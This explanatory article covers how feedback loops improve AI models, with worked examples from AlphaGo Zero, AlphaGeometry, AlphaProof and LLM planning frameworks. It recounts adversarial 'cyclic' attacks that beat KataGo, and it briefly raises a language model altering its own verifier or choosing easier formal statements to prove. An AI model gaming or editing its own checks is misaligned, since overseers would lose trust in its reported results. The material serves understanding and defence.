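# Feedback loops between AI models and their environments: how they improve models and when they become dangerous

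## What a feedback loop between a model and its environment consists of

In a feedback loop, the results of a system's outputs return to it and change its later outputs. Thermostats and savings accounts with compound interest both work this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly, and says that most technologies are arguably part of such a loop and that AI has been for a long time. The loops that matter most in AI contain a learned model. The model tries something, its environment returns a result, and part of what worked carries over to the next attempt.

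A language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It can write an essay, a computer program or a command for other software by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. The first stage of training uses a vast amount of existing text and adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable.

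Reinforcement learning usually comes later and needs no example to imitate. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more common. If a fixed check can compute the score, by comparing an answer with a key or running a program against tests, researchers call the reward verifiable. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models now rely on verifiable rewards. They also warn that the check is itself a program and can fail.

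### The four parts

Every feedback loop between a model and its environment has four parts. The proposer, usually a learned model, produces candidates. The environment is whatever the model acts on and gets results from, such as a game, a proof checker, a test suite, a computer network or people. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores the candidates. The fourth part is whatever the loop keeps from one round to the next, without which each round would start from the same place.

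*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop whose parts are easy to tell apart. The proposer was Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open language model, which wrote complete small video games from one-paragraph briefs. The environment was Godot, a program that runs such games. The verifier accepted a project only if Godot started it and exited without any parsing, loading or resource errors. The researchers added the accepted projects to 111 reference projects and retrained the model on the combined set. After three rounds, the share of attempts that launched without errors had risen from 8.8% to 42.2% on four types of game that the model had never trained on.

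They then changed only the verifier, keeping the proposer, the environment and the quantity of training material the same. The laxer verifier only opened the project and quit. It accepted 887 of the model's first 888 attempts, of which 73 passed the strict rule. A model retrained on the same number of projects accepted under the laxer rule produced projects that launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, which was no improvement.

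Other papers divide the loop differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes an agent (a model together with its instructions, memory and tools), a record of what the agent did, and the feedback, and returns a changed agent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) calls the component that makes the change the "optimiser". Both schemes are compatible with the four parts, but the four parts make it harder to overlook the verifier, where most of the problems start.

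A feedback loop can run without an outside verifier, but the model's output tends to get worse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly. With a verifier that threw out poor pictures, they ended up looking much like those of a generator trained on all 60,000 originals. The researchers attribute this to the verifier adding information that the model lacked. Their mathematical analysis, worked out for linear regression, also implies that in the long run the model converges on the knowledge built into the verifier, including its bias, so early gains level off or even reverse unless the verifier is perfect.

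### Where a gain can be kept

| Where the gain sits | What changes | How long it lasts | Who inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text in front of the model | Until the conversation ends | Nobody outside that conversation |
| The scaffold (the ordinary program around the model) | Stored notes, instructions, tools, code | Until someone, or the agent itself, edits or deletes it | Every later run on that scaffold, possibly with a different model |
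| The weights | The model itself | Until further training overwrites it or the version retires | Every copy and every user of that version |
| A successor model | The data, code or methods that go into the next model | As long as developers go on building from them | The next model, and often the ones after it |

A model that writes a program, reads the error message and fixes the bug is in a feedback loop, even though its weights don't change and nothing carries over to the next user. Gao and colleagues would not count this model as self-evolving, because they require a change to have a persistent effect on how the agent later behaves.

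The boundary between new weights and a successor is less clear than the table suggests. For a vision-and-language model, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes giving the latest trained version new hard questions and adding the answers that the verifiers confirmed to the data used to start training the next version. The developers had done this four times and saw consistent improvement. Zhou and colleagues likewise went back to the original Qwen model in every round and trained a new add-on to its weights, so only the stock of accepted projects carried over between rounds. Data can therefore pass both improvements and mistakes to later versions. A faulty project that the verifier wrongly accepts stays in the stock and helps train every later version.

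### Reinforcing and damping feedback

Feedback is reinforcing when the effects of a change push further in the same direction, as with the savings account. It is damping when they push the other way, as when a warm room causes the thermostat to switch the heating off. Zhou and colleagues' loop was reinforcing. From the same number of attempts per round, the model produced 67 usable projects, then 123, then 186, and each larger set was used to train the model that produced the next.

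A reinforcing loop can amplify faults as well as improvements. It may also strengthen itself for a while and then reach a limit, as in the following arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The developers collect 1,000 answers, discard those the verifier rejects, and retrain the model to reproduce the rest. Practitioners call this rejection sampling, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same steps.

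| Round | Right and wrong answers produced | Right and wrong answers accepted | Share right after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 900 | 90 and 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 and 500 | 450 and 50 | 90% |
| 3 | 900 and 100 | 810 and 10 | 98.8% |

The pattern is simpler in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

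If the verifier accepts correct answers with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, 9:1 and 81:1. The verifier itself doesn't improve, but more of the answers it accepts are correct each round because the model produces a larger share of correct answers.

This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the verifier's errors are random, by which Gupta and Joshi mean that they depend only on whether an answer is right. If the same wrong answers passed every time, the second round would filter out none of them (the section on reward hacking covers flawed verifiers). Random errors can do surprisingly little harm. In an experiment by Lv that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with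 clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%, so not all models tolerate errors this well.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar rule for reinforcement learning. Right answers become more common as long as the verifier is more likely to accept them than wrong ones, and noise mainly affects how fast this happens. In both their equations and the odds formula, a model can't improve on a question it never gets right, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied. Models that are only rarely right also run into trouble. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that the less capable the model, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example, half of the answers accepted in the first round are wrong. If the model had started with only 1% of its answers right, about 92% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

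The other assumption is that the model copies the accepted answers faithfully, but in practice it falls far short of this. Zhou and colleagues' strict rule rejects every project that fails to launch, so the formula would predict a perfect score after one round. The measured score instead rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and then 42.2%, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1.6, 2.8 and 1.6. Part of the gap arises because the test used different types of game from the training. The rest is presumably because selecting good answers doesn't guarantee that the model learns to produce them, with only 67 new examples in the first round.

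The formula matches their results in one respect. If a verifier accepts no wrong answers, the multiplier is unlimited, however many right answers the verifier rejects. In a second experiment, on programming problems, rejecting three quarters of the correct solutions made no measurable difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set, but accepting a quarter of the incorrect ones lowered performance by 1.6 percentage points.

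### Origins: Samuel and Good

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an early loop of this kind, in which a program for an IBM 704 played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Both scored positions by a weighted sum of features such as mobility. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during the game. If a neutral part of the program determined that Alpha had won or stood better at the end, Beta took over Alpha's scoring system. Samuel treated three failures as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, and the program then set Alpha's leading weight to zero. He later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta changed, because a single lucky win could pass on a bad scoring system.

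After 28 games, people described Samuel's checkers program as a better-than-average player, though it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote its program.

Arthur Samuel also ran into problems that resemble modern ones. He fixed one term in the checkers program's scoring, the advantage in pieces, so that the program could not change it. He noted that if this term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. Without the term, the program might have settled on a score that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. When early versions compared new evaluations with out-of-date ones, the weights swung back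 and forth, as happens in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback.

Samuel's program improved its play but not its way of learning. In 1965, the British mathematician Irving John Good extended the loop to the design of the machine itself in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In this version, the loop keeps each improved machine, which then proposes the next design.

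Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, as the passage on Bookmate puts it. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that even a machine that can do all AI research would lead to the explosion in cases where new ideas become harder to find.

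### What to ask of any loop

Feedback loops differ in who can alter the verifier. In Samuel's program, only Samuel could change the sign of the piece advantage. A language model with write access to the machine that runs its tests may be able to alter its own verifier. Gupta and Joshi list such access as one of the four points where errors enter training.

The length of a cycle varies between systems. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, and games averaged 68 moves, while one cycle of Seed1.5-VL's loop took a whole round of training. In the worked example, three cycles turn a model that is mostly wrong into one that is nearly always right. A self-reinforcing fault could spread in as few cycles, so the length of a cycle determines whether people have hours or months to notice it.

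A loop may have a human gate, a point at which a person must approve before the loop continues. Samuel could step in and restore an earlier state by hand, but his program did not wait for his approval, so it had no gate. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents which evolve without any human intervention were an aspiration rather than the norm. That does not establish whether a person in a given loop approves every change, only the release of a new model, or nothing until something has gone wrong.

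## AlphaGo Zero: self-play guided by tree search

The company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a computer program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo's training began with thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero skipped that step and started from random play (DeepMind, 2017).

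The proposer in this loop is a neural network combined with a search, and the environment is a simulated Go board. The verifier is the rule that determines who won a finished game. The network's weights carry over from one round to the next.

### How the search chooses a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single network with two outputs. For any position, it computes a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Before choosing a move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the network's most probable move. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time.

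Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the program updates the average score of every move on the path that led there. In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

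Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

In this formula, s is a position and a is a possible move. Q(s,a) is the average estimate from all the simulations that have played a in s. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to a before any search. "Visits to a" is the number of simulations that have tried a, "total visits" is the sum over all the moves available in s, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well in the simulations, while the second favours moves with a high P(s,a) that the search has rarely tried.

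Suppose that there are only two moves, that c is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through the position:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 96 | 0.20 | 0.8 × 10 ÷ 97 = 0.082 | 0.282 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.2 × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.400 | 0.300 |

Move A has both the higher probability and the better average, but the next simulation goes to B because B has had only four simulations. If that simulation reaches a strong position that the network scores at +0.9, B's average rises to +0.10 and its total to 0.435. A's total is then 0.283, so B gets the next simulation too. If the new position scores only −0.1, B's total falls to 0.235 and the search returns to A.

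When the simulations are over, the visit counts determine the move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that it plays the most visited move.

### What the network learns from the search

Every position in a training game gives the network two things to match: the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner. If B received 1,200 of the 1,600 visits in an early position, its target probability would be 75%, although the network had given it only 20%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

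(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result z (+1 or −1) and the network's estimate v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third discourages large weights θ, with k a small constant. In the example, the second term would fall from 1.26 to 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly.

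The retrained network then guides the next searches, which makes them stronger and gives the network better moves to copy. Like Samuel's later checkers program, AlphaGo Zero had a safeguard against promoting a player that was merely lucky. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced that network only if it won more than 55% of the games, and no human had to approve the change.

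The search is worth copying because it can work out consequences that the network can only estimate. For example, the network may misjudge a position in which one side can capture a large group in six moves. The search can simulate those six moves, and the network can then evaluate the easier position that remains after the capture. But most simulations stop before the end of the game, so the search still relies on the network's estimates. Without the game's final result as a second training target, the loop would come close to self-verification, in which the model that produced a candidate also judges it.

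### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed a similar method, called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The network, which they call the apprentice, learns to imitate the search, which they call the expert. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger.

Their experiments show the two halves of the cycle separately in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. First, a network learned to imitate a plain tree search well enough to win 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. The researchers then used that network to guide the same kind of search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

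After further rounds, the program beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion at Hex, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training. It also learned to estimate the winner from games played with the full search, while Anthony and colleagues used games the apprentice played without search, which took less computation. They found no need to test each new player before adopting it.

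Progress in such a loop depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice can match the expert. If search stopped adding strength, the network would have nothing left to learn from it. But search can still add strength to a fully trained network. In *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), an open reconstruction of DeepMind's method, doubling the amount of search added about 200 points to the fully trained program's Elo rating. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

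### The results

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips in the match, while its opponent used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. An internal tournament, with five seconds per move, gave these ratings:

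| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also learned from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The same network is therefore 2,130 points stronger with search than without it. Taken literally, that gap predicts more than 200,000 wins for every loss, which no match could confirm. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master is easier to check. It predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

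Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was already very strong by the time it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied a similar method to chess and shogi as well as Go, and beat leading programs in each. Other researchers have since used tree search to look for mathematical proofs, which the next section covers.

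### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an openly available Go program that learns much as AlphaZero did. It plays well above human level, and its network can compete with top professionals even without search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run positions through KataGo's network but had no access to the weights.

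The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. KataGo had surrounded a large area, but the scoring rules gave it no points there because a few of the adversary's stones were still on the board. The researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon. The adversary lost its next 1,000 games, so the researchers trained another one.

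The second adversary won by a different method, the cyclic attack, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, illustrates. The adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of stones. KataGo's stones then form a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

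| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but extra search clearly didn't solve the problem. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

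Amateurs could beat the adversary, so Wang and colleagues argued that it had found a specific weakness rather than a better way to play. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts to repair it

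In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two defenses developed for the study. The first defense alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

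| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones exposed | 512 | 81% |
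| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table are variants of the original ring, and all of them are about equally easy for people to defend against.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. Its December 2023 version lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but none of their defences made a program as reliable as a human player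 in these positions.

Top programs remain stronger than people in ordinary play. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start. A month later, the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately chaotic way, even after giving them a nine-stone head start (凤凰网科技, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This is his opinion rather than a measured win rate.

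### Why perfect rules leave positions untested

The rules of Go always give the correct winner, but only for games that have been played. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Even if all of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games had lasted the maximum of 722 moves, and every simulation had reached a new position, the program would have evaluated fewer than 10¹⁴ positions, so it has to generalise to the rest.

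Self-play tests this generalisation unevenly. If a program wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, its opponent, which is the same program, makes the same mistake and doesn't attack the ring. Neither side loses a game because of the error, so training doesn't correct it. DeepMind added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program might try any move, but noise is unlikely to produce a cyclic attack, which needs a long series of moves that look bad until the last one.

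A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the mistaken belief might be an overcount of the empty points next to a group, which a program has to count to judge whether the group is in danger. A network can do this by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours, but in a ring the count may travel all the way round and include the same points twice. The commenter estimated that this shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and was over 70% confident that using a convolutional network, combined with a shortage of examples, explained the weakness. The vision transformer's defeat counts against blaming the convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likeliest remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

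Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training falls short. The results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Anthony and colleagues had argued that tree search keeps a program from adapting too narrowly to its current opponent, because it considers several replies to each move. The KataGo results limit that claim, since a search guided by a mistaken network can dismiss a decisive reply.

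### Why the loop was safe to run unattended

DeepMind let AlphaGo Zero train for 40 days without human intervention. The exact rules of Go made this reasonable, because the program could raise its training score only by winning games. It also had no way to change the scoring or give itself more computing time, because its only possible actions were to place a stone or pass. And its moves had no effect outside the game, so the worst result of a bad move was a loss.

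These features kept the consequences of the blind spot small but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures could be dire in automated financial trading or self-driving vehicles.

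## AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and planning: language models joined to solvers

The rules of Go determine the winner only once a game is over. Older software for mathematics and planning can do more. A deduction engine can work out what follows from a set of facts, a proof checker can test every step of an argument, and a plan checker can find the step at which a plan fails. These programs don't learn, and they are poor at generating new ideas when the obvious steps are not enough. Language models generate plenty of ideas, many of them wrong, so researchers have tried combining them with these programs.

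### How AlphaGeometry adds a point to a diagram

Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry to prove theorems in plane geometry. It combines a symbolic engine with a small language model, as Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". It adds each new fact to its list and continues until it reaches the statement to prove or can derive nothing more. It also does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. For example, it can derive b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because b and d both equal half of a + c.

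The engine can only make deductions about points already in the diagram, and many proofs need an extra point. When the engine fails to find a proof, the language model proposes a construction and the engine tries again. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the task of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The engine applies its rules to AB = AC and runs out of new facts before reaching the goal.
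2. The model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now also has BD = DC, and it knows that D lies on the line BC. The triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and the shared side AD), so their angles match too. The angle at B therefore equals the angle at C.

If the engine had failed again, the model would have added another point, and this cycle could have continued for up to 16 rounds. The program explores many alternatives in parallel and keeps the 512 sequences of constructions to which the model assigns the highest probability.

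The model adds no deductions of its own to the proof, so a bad proposal wastes time but can't introduce a false step. The system keeps the new points and facts only while it works on the problem, and the model's weights don't change during that time.

Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so the researchers also used the engine to produce training material. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and let the engine derive whatever followed. For each conclusion, another procedure traced which facts the proof needed. Some proofs used points that the conclusion doesn't mention. For instance, a proof that HA is perpendicular to BC might use two other points, D and E. The procedure moved D and E out of the problem and into the proof, so that the model would learn to invent them. The whole process took 100,000 processors 72 hours and produced 100 million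 distinct examples, of which 9 million contained an invented point.

The test set consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

| What the researchers ran | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 proposing constructions | 15 |
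| Engine with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry used four graphics processors per problem and a pool of 10,000 ordinary processors shared among all 30 problems. It solved 25 of them, and still solved 21 when its search kept 8 candidate sequences instead of 512. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the 25 proofs is wrong, which would reduce the score to 24.

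Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, tested AlphaGeometry's successor on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 problems. AlphaGeometry2's symbolic engine solved 16 alone and 42 with its language models, while an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. Two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Google's Gemini, solved none.

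AlphaGeometry2 also gives the model more feedback than the first version, which indicated only that the engine had failed. The model now receives the facts the engine has derived and those it could derive if the goal were already true. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

### AlphaProof: training on variants of the problem

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A first step might divide the problem into two cases, n even and n odd. Lean then replaces the goal with two smaller ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it. Lean can express far more mathematics than AlphaGeometry's language, but AlphaProof has to search for the steps itself.

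Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof's training. A Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, using the AlphaZero method with proof steps in place of game moves. It trained on each proof that Lean accepted and could then attempt harder problems.

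This training continued during the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof generated variants of the contest problems and learned from the proofs it found, until it could solve the originals. For example, it might try a statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit, according to an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind that Rute (2024) described on the Lean community's forum.

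Variants help with the zero-odds problem from the worked example in the first section. A model that never proves the full statement may sometimes prove an easier version, and training on those proofs may make a proof of the full statement likely enough for the search to find.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

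Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't include a score for the model without Lean or the total computing used, so the contribution of each part is harder to judge than in AlphaGeometry. The test was also small, with only six problems. The researchers published their method in *Nature* in November 2025, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that they acknowledge its limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

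### Planning with a list of faults

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) argues that language models can't plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans and supplying rough background knowledge. In its framework, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and outside programs check it. If the programs find a fault, they describe it to the model, which tries again.

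Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to put A on B. The model proposes picking up A and placing it on B. A checker simulates the plan and reports that step 1 fails because C is on A. The model adds a step that moves C to the table, and the new plan passes. A constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, could do a similar job for a timetable or travel budget.

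A checker that identifies specific errors can greatly reduce the number of plans a model has to try. For example, a plan might have ten separate choices, each with three options of which only one works. If the checker reports only that the plan is wrong, the model might have to try all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If it identifies every faulty choice, two revisions are enough, provided that the model never repeats a rejected option.

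Real choices are rarely this separate, because fixing one step often breaks another. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) attributes many earlier claims of planning ability to tasks where such interactions hardly matter. In other cases, people repeated the prompt until they liked the plan, so they were checking the plans themselves.

LLM-Modulo comes from a position paper that relies mainly on earlier studies questioning whether models can plan or check their own work, along with two case studies. Even a sound checker guarantees only that a plan works in its own description of the world, so if that description omits a road closure, the checker will approve a route along that road.

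### What a formal checker leaves unchecked

Proof checkers have the same limitation. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what the person who posed the problem meant. A mistranslation can therefore produce a true theorem that answers a different question, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out.

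This happened with one of AlphaGeometry's best-known results. The first problem of the 2004 IMO is to prove that two circles drawn from a triangle ABC share a point on the side BC. In the translation into AlphaGeometry's language, this point was called P and the goal was to prove that P, B and C lie on one line.

But a side is only the part of the line between two corners. If B is at 0 and C is at 4 on a number line, a point P at 6 satisfies the formal statement but isn't on the side. The translation omitted the requirement that P lie between B and C.

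AlphaGeometry proved the formal version without using the fact that another point, O, was the midpoint of BC. Trinh and colleagues present this as the discovery of a more general theorem, though they note that it doesn't guarantee P lies between B and C. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish everything the contest asked for. An unused premise may mean that a theorem is more general than anyone had noticed, but it can also be a sign that the formal version omits part of the original problem.

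Translation errors are easier to catch when they make a statement false. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate geometry problems, then tested numerically whether each conclusion was true. Fewer than 20% of the problems were translated and passed the test automatically. Such a test would not have caught the error in the 2004 problem, because the weaker statement is true. For AlphaGeometry2, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the system's language could express.

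Other errors make a problem trivial. If a translation requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, no such number exists, and any conclusion follows from the premises. Problems that ask for "all pairs" with some property also need care, because "the set of all pairs with that property" is a correct but uninformative answer. AlphaProof gave a specific answer to such a problem in 2024, the single pair (1, 1). In a forum discussion between Wieser, Tacmon and Morrison (2025), Tacmon observed that the Lean proof confirms this answer without showing how anyone would guess it.

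Mistranslations matter less in training than in competition. A proof of the wrong statement is still valid mathematics, and AlphaProof could learn from disproving a statement that the translation had made false. This is probably why Google DeepMind let Gemini translate a million training problems but had people translate the six competition problems.

A system that writes both the formal statement and the proof controls part of its own verifier, since it could choose a statement that is easier to prove. One safeguard is to have someone else write the statement in advance. Lean's public leaderboard does this by publishing formal statements without proofs. In September 2026, a program called Axiom Prover ranked first, with 264 solved.

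### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By 2026, these questions also applied to research mathematics. In August, OpenAI published ten results by one of its models, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Lean can't check citations, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

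On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and related arguments or consequences. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems.

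Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 would have Lean proofs and the other 216 would depend on informal arguments. OpenAI has said that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

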